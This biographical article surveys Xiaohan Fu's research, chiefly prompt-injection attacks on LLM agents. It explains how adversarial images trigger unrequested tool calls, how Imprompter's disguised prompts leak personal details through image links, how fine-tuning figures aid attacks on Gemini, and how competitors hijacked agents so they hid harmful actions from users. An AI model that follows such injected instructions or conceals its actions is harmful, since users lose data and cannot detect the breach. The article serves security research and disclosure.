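# Xiaohan Fu: career and research on attacks against LLM agents

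## Education, career and collaborators

Xiaohan Fu is a computer scientist who works on the security of AI systems that can take actions as well as generate text. Fu did doctoral research at the University of California San Diego (UC San Diego), first on the sensors and controls of large buildings and, from 2023, also on attacks against language models. By March 2026 Fu was publishing from Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. Fu's best-known paper, *Imprompter* (2024), showed that an attacker can compute unreadable prompts that make commercial chatbots leak a user's personal details.

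The work matters because companies now give language models access to systems such as inboxes, code repositories and clinics' records. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead its reader, but an outsider who learns to steer a model with this access can use all the systems it is connected to. The problem was still unsolved in early 2026, when *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported successful attacks on all 13 models tested. Fu was one of the paper's four lead contributors.

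### The terms, with an email assistant as the example

A large language model (LLM) takes in text, and often images, and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools, such as email, a browser or a code interpreter, that let it act. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is text in a set format, such as the name of a mail-search function followed by the words to search for. The surrounding software then carries out the call.

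If a user asks the assistant whether anything urgent has come in, the model writes a tool call to fetch the unread mail. The software adds the messages to the model's input, and the model then either writes another tool call or answers the user. The input now contains both the user's request and a stranger's email, and nothing in this arrangement guarantees that the model will follow only the user's instructions.

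Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places instructions in the model's input to make the model act against the user's wishes. In a direct prompt injection, the instructions are in the user's own message, for example because the user copied a useful-looking prompt from a website. (Some writers also call it direct prompt injection when the user is the attacker.) In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material the agent reads during a task, such as a web page, file or email.

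In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues built, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. One of the messages is a fake marketing email containing instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the agent does both and gives the user a harmless-looking summary. The user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect the marketing email.

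That attack uses ordinary sentences, but an attacker can also use a computer to create an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model responds as the attacker intends. Roughly, the attacker starts with some text or a picture, measures which small changes bring the model's output closer to the desired one, keeps those changes, and repeats. The result can look like gibberish or like a normal photograph attached to an email.

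An attacker can take those measurements more easily with access to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and calculate directly how a change in the input would shift the output. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the parameters private, so outsiders can usually only send inputs and see the outputs. Much of Fu's research on attacks concerns ways around that restriction.

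### Buildings and sensors

Fu's earliest paper with Rajesh Gupta, a two-page conference contribution from 2020, was about zone-by-zone air handling in commercial buildings. Gupta is a professor of computer science who, according to UC San Diego's *About Rajesh*, leads the university's Microelectronic Embedded Systems Lab. (Embedded systems are computers built into other equipment, such as a thermostat.) dblp's *Xiaohan Fu*, an entry in a public bibliography of computer science, lists eleven works by the two between 2020 and 2025, counting each preprint or demonstration together with its main paper.

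Bibliographies sort papers by author name, so one page can mix papers by two people called Xiaohan Fu. Attribution is fairly safe for papers that share coauthors with the UC San Diego work, but other papers need different evidence.

Part of Fu's research on buildings supplied data for other researchers. Teaching a program to run a building's heating by trial and error is slow, and its mistakes affect the occupants. Batch reinforcement learning avoids this by learning a control policy from records of past operation. Hsin-Yu Liu, Fu, Gupta and two others released B2RL, an open dataset for this method, in 2022. A year later, Yuexin Bian, Fu and colleagues published BEAR-Data, an analysis of an open dataset from a multi-zone building. Bian, Fu, Gupta and Yuanyuan Shi then turned to controlling buildings. Their 2024 preprint on ventilation and temperature uses partial differential equations, the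 usual way to model the movement of air and heat, in a differentiable form, so an optimiser can compute how a small change in the controls will change the outcome.

Other papers were about sensing more generally. Fu worked with Xiyuan Zhang and others on using physical laws to clean up noisy sensor data (2023), with Jiayun Zhang and others on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data (2024), and with Shuheng Li and others on recognising human activities from different kinds of signals (2025). Fu also co-wrote a short 2023 paper with John Pedraz, Anthony Rowe and Gupta on finding faults in buildings with mixed reality, which overlays computer graphics on a view of the actual room.

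Of Fu's building projects, Playground comes closest to security. "Playground: A Safe Building Operating System", which Fu wrote as first author with Yihao Liu, Jason Koh, Dezhi Hong, Gupta and Gabe Fierro, appeared in 2024 at ICCPS, a conference on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. A building operating system does for a building roughly what Windows does for a laptop. It sits between the equipment and the programs that use it, so a program can read a room's temperature regardless of who made the thermostat. Fierro had worked on the idea for years, and had proposed an extensible building operating system with Culler at UC Berkeley in *XBOS* (2015).

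A program that only reads temperatures can do little physical harm, but one that can also write to the ventilation controls can overheat a room or cut off its air, whether through malice or a bug. Whoever runs the building therefore has good reason to limit what each program can access. Anyone who connects a language model to an inbox faces a similar problem, which Fu took up in 2026 as a coauthor of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. The building project may have prepared Fu for this work, but the similarity between the two problems is the only evidence of that.

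### The turn to language models

Earlence Fernandes joined UC San Diego in 2022, two years after Fu's first paper with Gupta. UC San Diego's *Faculty Profiles* says he builds secure systems for emerging technologies and lists cyber-physical systems, mixed reality and machine learning among his interests. That range makes Fu's move from buildings to language models seem a smaller change than the paper titles suggest. Fernandes was already recognized in computer security when he arrived; UC San Diego's *Earlence Fernandes* lists a best-paper award from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's main conferences.

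Fu and Fernandes published their first joint paper in October 2023, on altered images that make language models misuse tools. *Imprompter*, which used disguised text, followed a year later. In 2025 the IEEE symposium published a study led by Andrey Labunets that used a service for customising closed-weight models to compute attacks on them.

Fu continued earlier lines of research after starting to study attacks. Playground appeared after the image study, and Fu was still publishing on activity recognition in 2025. Several collaborators also worked in both areas. Shuheng Li and Zihan Wang worked on the image study and *Imprompter*, and dblp also lists both on the federated-learning paper. Yihao Liu worked on Playground and then *Imprompter*. Gupta co-wrote both attack papers, as did Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, a specialist in language processing who does not appear in the building work.

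Fu also worked for years with Dezhi Hong and Jingbo Shang. Hong worked with Fu on five projects, from the air-handling paper in 2020 to Playground and the federated-learning paper in 2024. Shang coauthored the three sensing and learning papers and, in May 2025, a preprint about the quality of code written by language models, with Feng Yao as first author. The preprint's method, REAL, trains a model with feedback from program analysis, which automatically checks code for defects. Shang's name on the preprint is the best reason to think that the Fu listed there is the one from UC San Diego.

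No source establishes whether Gupta, Fernandes or both formally advised Fu's doctorate. Gupta has been Fu's coauthor the longest, since before Fernandes arrived. Fernandes is listed last on all three attack papers, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher in this field. Neither fact is conclusive, because people also write papers with professors who are not their advisers. It is also unclear whether Fu completed the doctorate, and when. Neither dblp, as of November 2025, nor the csauthors.net page *Xiaohan Fu* lists a dissertation, but this is weak evidence because such indexes miss many theses.

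### Meta and Gray Swan AI

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists a Xiaohan Fu at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab. A large group at Meta and Ohio State University released it as a preprint in October 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning later accepted it. It is plausible but unproven that this is the same person. The subject and dates fit, and dblp files the preprint with the UC San Diego papers, but all of this could also happen if two researchers shared the name. The only other link is that a Bo Liu is listed on both this paper and BEAR-Data, and Bo Liu is a common name. The affiliation also doesn't show whether Fu had an internship or a job at Meta.

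The paper is about making agents more capable. Developers mostly train agents to imitate an expert's successful steps, so an agent that learns to book flights this way never sees what happens after someone enters an invalid date. Reinforcement learning would let it try things out, but requires a score for each attempt, which most websites don't provide. Zhang and colleagues look for a method between the two. At each step of an expert's demonstration, the model proposes alternative actions, the software carries them out, and the resulting states, including error messages, become training material.

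They use this material in two ways. In the first, which they call implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the state s′ that follows when it takes action a in state s. Training minimises the sum of −log p(s′ | s, a) over all the recorded steps, so the loss is higher when the model gave a low probability to what happened. Ordinary imitation training comes afterwards. In one simulated household, 21,031 expert steps yielded 189,279 examples for implicit world modelling. In the second, self-reflection, the model writes out why the expert's action was better than the alternatives, given what each led to, and then trains on that reasoning.

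Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight test environments, in some cases with half the expert data or less, and they gave reinforcement learning a better starting point where a score existed. Fu and Xiyao Wang contributed the experiments on Tau-Bench, a customer service simulation in which an agent talks to simulated customers, makes tool calls and must follow a company's written policies. The group used the retail portion.

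Fu's link to Gray Swan AI is better supported, since the company works on the subject Fu had studied since 2023. It sells adversarial testing and protective software to AI developers and other businesses. It also runs an online arena where more than 23,000 people look for ways to break AI systems, according to Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security*. The competition paper of March 2026 lists Fu among the company's authors, alongside its co-founders Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* lists the paper as company research. These author credits don't give a job title or starting date, and no staff page or personal site confirms the role.

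*CocoaBench* (April 2026) is the latest dated source that places Fu at Gray Swan AI, and it lists Fu under "Conceptualization and Advising". CocoaBench is a set of 153 human-written tasks for testing general-purpose agents, and nearly all of them require some mix of looking at images, searching the web and writing code. The two best systems at the time each solved 45.1% of the tasks. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which solved only 36.6% in the simpler software that the team built for comparing models, so the results depended a good deal on the software around the model.

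A script grades each task only by the agent's final output. This is reasonable for measuring ability, because checking every click would be impractical, but it would be a poor way to look for attacks. The hijacked email assistant also gave an acceptable final answer, even though a tool call it made along the way did the damage.

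## Images and disguised prompts that make agents misuse tools

Fu's first published attack appeared in *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It altered ordinary pictures so that a model would give an acceptable answer to the user's question and also write a harmful tool call that the user never asked for, such as one that deletes all their email. Chat software usually hides tool calls, so the user would see only the answer.

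### The 2023 image study

Other researchers had attacked models that use tools. Kai Greshake and others hid written instructions in web pages, but a careful user could find the instructions by reading the text the model received. Eugene Bagdasaryan and others computed images that made a model produce a sentence of their choice, but only in reply to one particular question, and an odd sentence does little harm. Fu and colleagues, who posted their paper on 4 October 2023, wanted an attack that was hard to see, worked whatever the user asked and reached the user's accounts.

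The study assumes an attacker who can post a picture on social media or a web page but can't control what the user asks. Its most demanding assumption is that the attacker also has the model's parameters. The model was LLaMA-Adapter, an open-source system that converts a picture into a series of numerical codes and processes them along with the user's words.

Starting from a picture x, a computer uses the parameters to search for a small change δ that makes this sum as low as possible:

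−log P(a | y, c, x + δ) − λ₁ log P(y | c, x + δ) + λ₂‖δ‖

Here c is the user's question, y is the model's normal answer and a is the attacker's tool call. P is the model's probability of producing the text before the bar, given the input after it. The first term is low when the model is likely to add the tool call to its answer, the second when it is likely to give the normal answer, and the third when the picture has barely changed. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. Fu and colleagues averaged over many questions, some unrelated to the picture, so that the attack would not depend on one wording.

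They tried five tool calls on three pictures. Because results varied widely between attempts, they made three attempts each time and reported the best, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. The abstract's figure of about 98% for correctly formatted tool calls applies to the easier targets. Calls to delete or send email were correctly formatted in 86% to 100% of tests when the user asked about the picture, and in 31% to 78% when the question was unrelated to it.

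A correctly formatted call may still not do what the attacker wanted. With one picture, 86% of the calls to send a longer email were well formed, but none had exactly the intended contents. Attacks on the two hardest targets mostly failed. Booking a flight takes a longer and stricter piece of text, which the best picture produced in 46% of tests. For an image link that would send the user's own words to the attacker, the best picture got the format right in 34% of tests, and no picture got the words right in more than 10%.

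Fu and colleagues measured how noticeable the changes were with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch for brightness, contrast and structure. Identical pictures score 1, and the paper treats 0.9 as the level above which people typically see no difference. The altered pictures scored between 0.87 and 0.94. When the researchers stopped penalising visible changes and let the picture change faster, one picture produced the flight booking in 98% of tests with picture-related questions, but its SSIM score fell to 0.51. The study didn't produce a well-hidden picture that could also trigger a difficult tool call.

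The evidence that the answers stayed normal is weaker. Three graduate students judged a sample of answers, and the share they found natural and reasonable fell under attack from 48% to 37% for questions about the picture and from 86% to 77% for other questions. The model often answered picture questions poorly even without the attack, which made a bad answer less suspicious. Given three normal answers and one produced under attack, GPT-4 picked the attacked one as the odd one out 83% of the time for picture questions, compared with 25% by chance. Fu and colleagues set this measure aside because it predicted the students' judgments badly. Their decision is reasonable if the concern is what a user would notice from a single answer, but the attack clearly changed the answers more than the students' ratings suggest.

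The study tested only LLaMA-Adapter, and Fu and colleagues left open whether the pictures would work on other models. A survey, *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* (2024), classed the work as a "tool-misusing" attack by a third party rather than by the user. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) later reported altered pictures that steered several models, for purposes that included privacy breaches, so the weakness was not unique to LLaMA-Adapter.

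### Imprompter and the disguised prompt

Leaking data through an image link mostly failed in 2023 but became the main result of *Imprompter* a year later. Fu and six coauthors made the task easier. The model only had to pick out some personal details or keywords instead of copying the user's words exactly, and it no longer had to give a normal answer as well.

Suppose a job applicant pastes a cover letter into a chatbot, with a name, phone number and address at the top. The applicant adds a prompt from a prompt-sharing website that supposedly works best for such letters. The prompt looks like a jumble of languages and symbols, but it makes the model pick out the personal details and write an image link, which chatbots normally use to show a picture in an answer. The link's web address leads to the attacker's server and contains the applicant's details.

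The applicant's browser then requests the picture as it would any other, and the request carries the details to the server. The server sends back a single transparent pixel, so the applicant sees an empty reply, assumes the prompt doesn't work and tries another one.

The attacker controls the prompt and the server but has never seen the conversation, so one prompt has to work on many different conversations. Fu's team collected sample conversations and prepared, for each one, the tool call that would leak its contents. (An image link counts as a tool call here, because the software acts on it.) They then searched for a text x that minimises

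L(x) = −(1/N) Σⱼ [log P(yⱼ | cⱼ, x) + λ log P(s | cⱼ, x)]

The sum runs over N sample conversations, where cⱼ is one conversation, x is the disguised prompt that comes after it, and yⱼ is the tool call that would leak the conversation's details. P is again the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, so L is low when the leaking tool call is likely after every conversation. The opening that all the tool calls share is s, and λ sets how much extra weight it gets.

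The opening is already part of each yⱼ, so the second term counts it again. Fu's team did this because a wrong character in the opening can leave the software with no tool call to carry out, while a wrong word among the leaked details loses only that detail.

The unreadable text that disguises the prompt results from the team's search method; nothing in the formula rewards it. A prompt consists of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, and a token can't be changed slightly as a pixel's colour can. The team therefore adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson published in 2023 for getting models to answer forbidden questions. Fu later published with Kolter and Fredrikson at Gray Swan AI. At each step, the computer uses the model's parameters to estimate which replacement tokens would lower L, tries a sample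 of them and keeps the best.

The attacker needs open weights to get these estimates. Without the estimates, the attacker would have to test replacements blindly, and there are far too many to try them all. Later work found a partial workaround for closed-weight models. With the estimates, the search usually took less than a day, and for the smaller models it needed only one graphics processor.

The team began with an instruction in ordinary English, because searches that started from meaningless characters almost never succeeded. They could then bar English words from the replacements, which pushed the search towards other languages and symbols with a similar effect on the model. According to a footnote, some of the finished prompt's purpose shows once the reader knows what to look for, and the attacker's web address stays legible. The paper's claim that "the only way to determine what it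 does is to try it out" is therefore a little too strong.

Fu's team measured how well the prompts were disguised by their perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. Ordinary English scored below 10 on the model they used, while most of the finished prompts scored in the thousands or tens of thousands. High perplexity doesn't necessarily mean that a person would fail to understand the text.

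One possible defence is to reject any input whose perplexity is too high. According to the paper, this may not be reliable, because attackers may find unreadable prompts with low perplexity and some harmless prompts have high perplexity. Such a filter would still probably have stopped the published prompts.

### From open weights to commercial chatbots

The developers of some commercial chatbots also release models that closely resemble the ones in their products. The French company Mistral AI had released the parameters of Mistral Nemo and offered a Nemo model in its chatbot, LeChat. The Chinese chatbot ChatGLM had a related open-weight model, GLM-4-9B. Fu's team computed prompts on the downloadable models and then entered them in the two chatbots. The team didn't know the chatbots' exact parameters, but hoped that models from the same family would respond similarly to the same odd text.

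For the attack that leaks personal details, they took 49 real conversations from the public WildChat collection, all about job, visa or other applications, and replaced redacted details with invented ones. They used 24 conversations to compute the prompts and 25 to test them. The test conversations averaged 7.4 personal details each. They ran every prompt once per conversation on each product, and also tried an undisguised English instruction with the same purpose.

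| Chatbot | Prompt | Conversations with a correctly formed link | Share of extracted terms that were personal details | Share of personal details extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat | Disguised | 25 of 25 | 70.4% | 41.2% |
| LeChat | Plain English | 11 of 25 | 80.2% | 48.2% |
| ChatGLM | Disguised, first version | 24 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGLM | Disguised, second version | 23 of 25 | 34.7% | 63.0% |
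| ChatGLM | Plain English | 10 of 25 | 89.1% | 48.1% |

The last two columns cover only the conversations with a correctly formed link.

The abstract gives a success rate of nearly 80% for the attack on LeChat, but this figure matches the test on the downloadable model, where 79.8% of the extracted terms were personal details. On LeChat itself the share was 70.4%, although every conversation produced a link. Both figures somewhat understate the attack's accuracy, because the prompt also asked for the subject of the conversation and the scoring counted such terms as errors. Neither figure measures the share of attacks that worked or the share of a user's details that leaked.

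A rough measure of the damage is the share of conversations with a link multiplied by the share of details extracted from them. By that measure, on LeChat the disguised prompt extracted about 41% of all the personal details and the plain instruction about 21%. On ChatGLM, the more effective disguised prompt extracted about 58% and the plain instruction 19%. The sample is small, so even 25 successes out of 25 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%.

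A second test used everyday conversations and asked only for keywords. LeChat produced a correctly formed link in 84.7% of the 98 conversations, and ChatGLM in 99.0%. Of the words LeChat extracted, 70.1% appeared in the conversation, compared with 62.5% for ChatGLM. When an attack failed in either test, the chatbot had usually extracted the keywords but listed them as ordinary text instead of writing the link. This would also show the user that something was wrong.

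ChatGLM's results show that attacks can transfer unpredictably from a downloadable model to the product. The first disguised prompt extracted 22.0% of the personal details on the downloadable model but none on the product, where it leaked only a piece of the prompt itself. The second extracted 16.8% on the downloadable model and 63.0% on the product. Fu's team suspected that the product ran a much larger and rather different model. An attacker can't rely on the local test alone, but can easily check a few prompts on the product.

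The team ran other parts of the study only in the laboratory. Meta's chatbot removes web addresses that the model generates, so they built a separate agent on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. Their two best prompts produced correct tool calls in 79.0% and 81.6% of tests, not far above the 72.3% for a plain instruction.

They also tested picture attacks again, this time on Google's PaliGemma. All six altered pictures produced correct tool calls in more than 80% of tests, a large improvement on the image-link results of 2023, but the pictures' similarity scores were only 0.58 to 0.79. Fu's team found no commercial product that met their requirements for a picture attack, so neither study shows such an attack working on a real service.

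### Disclosure and reception

Fu's team reported the problem to Mistral on 9 September 2024. Mistral rated it medium severity and, on 13 September, stopped LeChat from loading images from outside servers. The team confirmed that the fix worked. According to Fu's project site, the attack then produced only an image placeholder in the conversation. This suggests that the model still wrote the link but the software no longer acted on it, which is the kind of defence outside the model that Fu argued for in 2026.

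ChatGLM's developers were slower. The team first contacted them on 18 September and tried several channels before they replied on 18 October that they had begun working on the problem. The attack still worked on 21 October. There seems to be no public record of whether the developers finished the fix.

By then the leak was an old problem. Roman Samoilenko had demonstrated it on ChatGPT in April 2023, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (2023). Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat and Anthropic fixed it in Claude, but OpenAI at first declined to, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. OpenAI began checking image addresses in December 2023, as Willison reported in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (2023). The same flaw also turned up in GitHub's coding assistant. Willison's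 *GitHub Copilot Chat* (2024) lists five earlier products that had it and describes GitHub's fix, which was to block images from untrusted domains. LeChat lacked a defence that some of its competitors had adopted the year before.

*Imprompter* received press coverage in October 2024, including an article by Matt Burgess in WIRED. Cluley (2024), in *AI chatbots can be tricked by hackers into stealing your data*, emphasised the theft of personal information. Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, was more interested in how the prompt was disguised, which he considered the new part of the work.

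Willison's view is mostly right, but the disguised prompts were also more reliable than plain English on both products. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the search, because Fu's team tried only one plain instruction on them and an attacker could keep rewording it. On the downloadable models, the advantage varied. In the keyword test on Mistral Nemo, the plain instruction produced a correct link 86% of the time, and the best disguised prompt did so 90% of the time. On GLM-4-9B, the plain instruction for an image link never worked, while the two disguised prompts worked in 84% and 90% of tests.

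A more serious objection is that the user has to be persuaded to submit the prompt. Mistral made this point in its *Changelog*, which credits Fu and Fernandes with the report, and added that no user was affected. Fu's team answered that people already share optimised prompts online and may paste a malicious one by mistake. This is plausible, but the study didn't test how many people would paste a block of gibberish below their own cover letter, and the gibberish could put some of them off.

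The paper also suggests indirect prompt injection, but in the product tests the prompt was in the user's own message. Later cases show that the leak doesn't depend on the user pasting a prompt. PromptArmor, a security company, reported in *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* that instructions in a document or web page could make HuggingChat leak data through image links. PromptArmor had told HuggingFace in 2025 and received no response. The disguise matters less in such an attack because the user may never look at the text containing the instructions. It helps most when a person sees the prompt before using it, as Mistral described.

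Automatic image loading was still a security problem in 2026. In May, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Permiso Security had found ChatGPT fetching images from web pages it had just summarised and displaying the pages' links as clickable. Permiso was concerned about phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone with a message that looks trustworthy. This did not require a disguised prompt.

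## Testing proprietary models

*Imprompter* depended on open weights, so Fu's team could attack a commercial chatbot only if its developer had also released a similar model. Fu's next two attack studies tested closed-weight models directly. One used information from a Google service for software developers. In the other, several hundred people competed for prizes by writing attacks by hand.

### Fun-tuning and Google's Gemini

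Many developers of closed-weight models offer fine-tuning, a service that trains a model further on a customer's own examples and gives the customer figures on how the training is going. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that an outsider can compute prompt injections using these figures, which provide some of the information that would otherwise require access to the model's parameters. Fu was the fourth of five authors.

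The team tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.0 Pro on 40 examples from PurpleLlama, a public set of security tests. In each example, a web page, piece of code or other document contains an instruction to mislead the user, for instance by giving a wrong answer. The team compared the original human-written instructions with versions that a computer had strengthened.

| Model | Handwritten instruction | Strengthened without the service's figures | Strengthened with the service's figures |
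|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison. It gives the results of the same search using random numbers in place of the service's figures. Any search had an advantage over the handwritten instruction because the team kept the best version it found for each example. Compared with the random search, the leaked information added about 21 percentage points on each model, roughly half of the total improvement.

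Labunets and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model followed the attacker's instruction without warning the user about the trick. PurpleLlama's own scoring could accept an answer that merely contained the attacker's number, even if it included such a warning. The results cover only misleading text, because the models had no inbox or other tool to misuse. Attempts to send users to a fake password page worked in only about 10% of cases on 1.5 Flash and 20% on 1.0 Pro.

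The attacks also worked on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash in 89.0% of tests, but there the random search did almost as well, at 85.5%. The team suggested that the newer model might be better at following instructions, including an attacker's.

Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google on 18 November 2024, and Google restricted some of the service's settings in early April 2025. They doubted that such restrictions could be a general solution, since honest customers need the same settings and figures to train their models well.

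### A competition to hijack agents

Fu's next attack study came from Gray Swan AI in March 2026. The company's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was a public red-teaming competition, in which participants attack a system to expose its weaknesses. It lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). The programme of a Stanford event in June (Stanford, 2026) lists Fu, still affiliated with Gray Swan, as the speaker on the resulting paper by Dziemian and colleagues.

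The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that worked on the study, explains why it used human attackers in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Models are increasingly resistant to known attacks, so a fixed test shows little about how well they would resist someone who keeps inventing new ones.

The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools such as email or smart-home controls, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. Participants wrote text that the agent would come across during its task, and the model then produced its next turn. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

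Two judges checked this. The tool judge looked for the harmful action. The prompt judge, a language model, scored the agent's last turn against criteria written for each scenario, such as whether the reply concealed the attack. The prompt judge did not receive the attacker's text, which could have influenced it too.

Requiring the attack to stay hidden makes the test harder for the attacker and closer to the worst case for the user, because a user who sees that the assistant has just forwarded their files to a stranger can at least change their passwords.

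Results also depend on how attempts are scored. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of similar attacks, the average success rate was 19.6% when judged by a language model and 15.4% when checked against fixed rules. A difference of a few percentage points between two studies may therefore come from the scoring.

### What the participants achieved

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. The overall attack success rate was therefore

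8,648 / 271,588 ≈ 0.032, or about 3.2%.

The rates behind this average varied widely across the 13 models. The rate was 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a difficult science test was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models resisted attacks better.

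These rates understate how often the agents did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also satisfied the prompt judge, which gives the 8.5% rate. For Opus 4.5, only 24% of harmful actions satisfied the judge, so its 0.5% rate implies harmful actions in about 2% of attempts. The larger figures are a better measure of how often an agent might delete a company's files, since the files are lost whether or not the agent mentions it.

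After the competition, Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. An attacker who can break the most resistant model can therefore expect to break many others, although the sample included only 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5.

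Participants had a large advantage over most real attackers because they saw the agent's conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on the risk from a single turn. That claim is too strong, because the rates average over everyone's attempts, including beginners' failures and early experiments. A skilled attacker who prepares an attack and sends only the best version could do better than the average, even without seeing the conversation.

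Other choices also made the models easier to attack. Gray Swan asked for the developers' additional filters to be switched off where possible, and most models ran without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it replies. Reasoning may help models resist attacks. In the repeated attacks, the open-weight model Kimi K2 failed 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it, though one model is not much evidence for how the others would have changed. Dziemian and colleagues said they wanted to test all models with and without reasoning in the next round.

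Effort was also uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro faced about 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 about 12,000, and participants could choose where to concentrate. Dziemian and colleagues accept that the absolute rates don't measure the security of real products, but they defend the ranking, which stayed largely the same as attempts accumulated. That stability is a good reason to trust the large differences, such as the one between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it doesn't justify reading much into a gap of half a percentage point.

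The organisers also had money at stake. Gray Swan's announcement of the results ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration of its products. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company also helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design. Meta helped to develop the scenarios.

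Gray Swan built the benchmark and wrote the report, according to the paper's contribution statement. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute commented on the scoring and received the full data, so they can check the ranking. Outside researchers can download the competition software and 95 of the attacks, which is enough to repeat the method but not to verify the published rates.

### How to read a low success rate

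A rate of 0.5% seems reassuring until the attacker tries again. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures and reuse what works, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than the formula assumes. In the competition, 63 of the successful submissions were nearly identical, and together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

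The formula can also be too pessimistic when attacks are repeated. If a model resists an attack, 200 copies of it will mostly fail for the same reason. Some scenarios are also much harder than others. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. Suppose, as a simplification, that they spread their attempts evenly, that those 13 scenarios were equally easy and that the other 24 were impossible. Each attempt would then have about a 1.4% chance of success in the 13 and no chance in the other 24, for the same 0.5% average. For a scenario picked at random, the chance of a success within 200 attempts would be about 33%, roughly half of what the simple formula gives.

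Measured results show the same pattern. On another Gray Swan benchmark, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The single-attempt rate was also nine times the same model's rate in the competition, because this benchmark used only very strong attacks.

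It therefore helps to also report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. For Opus 4.5 in the competition, this share was 35%, although only 0.5% of all attempts succeeded. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both measures for its open-weight model, Beam, which Gray Swan tested with an automated attacker called Shade. Shade made up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Outside biology and chemistry, attempts rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios Shade could still find an attack that worked.

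The number of successful attacks can be equally misleading. Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents became easier to hijack after training on more attacks, and warned that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. Dziemian and colleagues left repeated strategies in their data because they saw no clearly right way to remove them, so their 8,648 successes are not a count of distinct weaknesses.

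### Later rounds and newer models

Newer models have replaced most of those in the original competition. Gray Swan held another round in early 2026 and further rounds in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection. Developers have begun to report results on the accompanying benchmark when they release a model. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 broadly effective attacks, and Anthropic switched to it after its models nearly reached a perfect score on an older test, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

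In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the results that Anthropic had published with Claude Opus 5. The table, from Schneier (2026), gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
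| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

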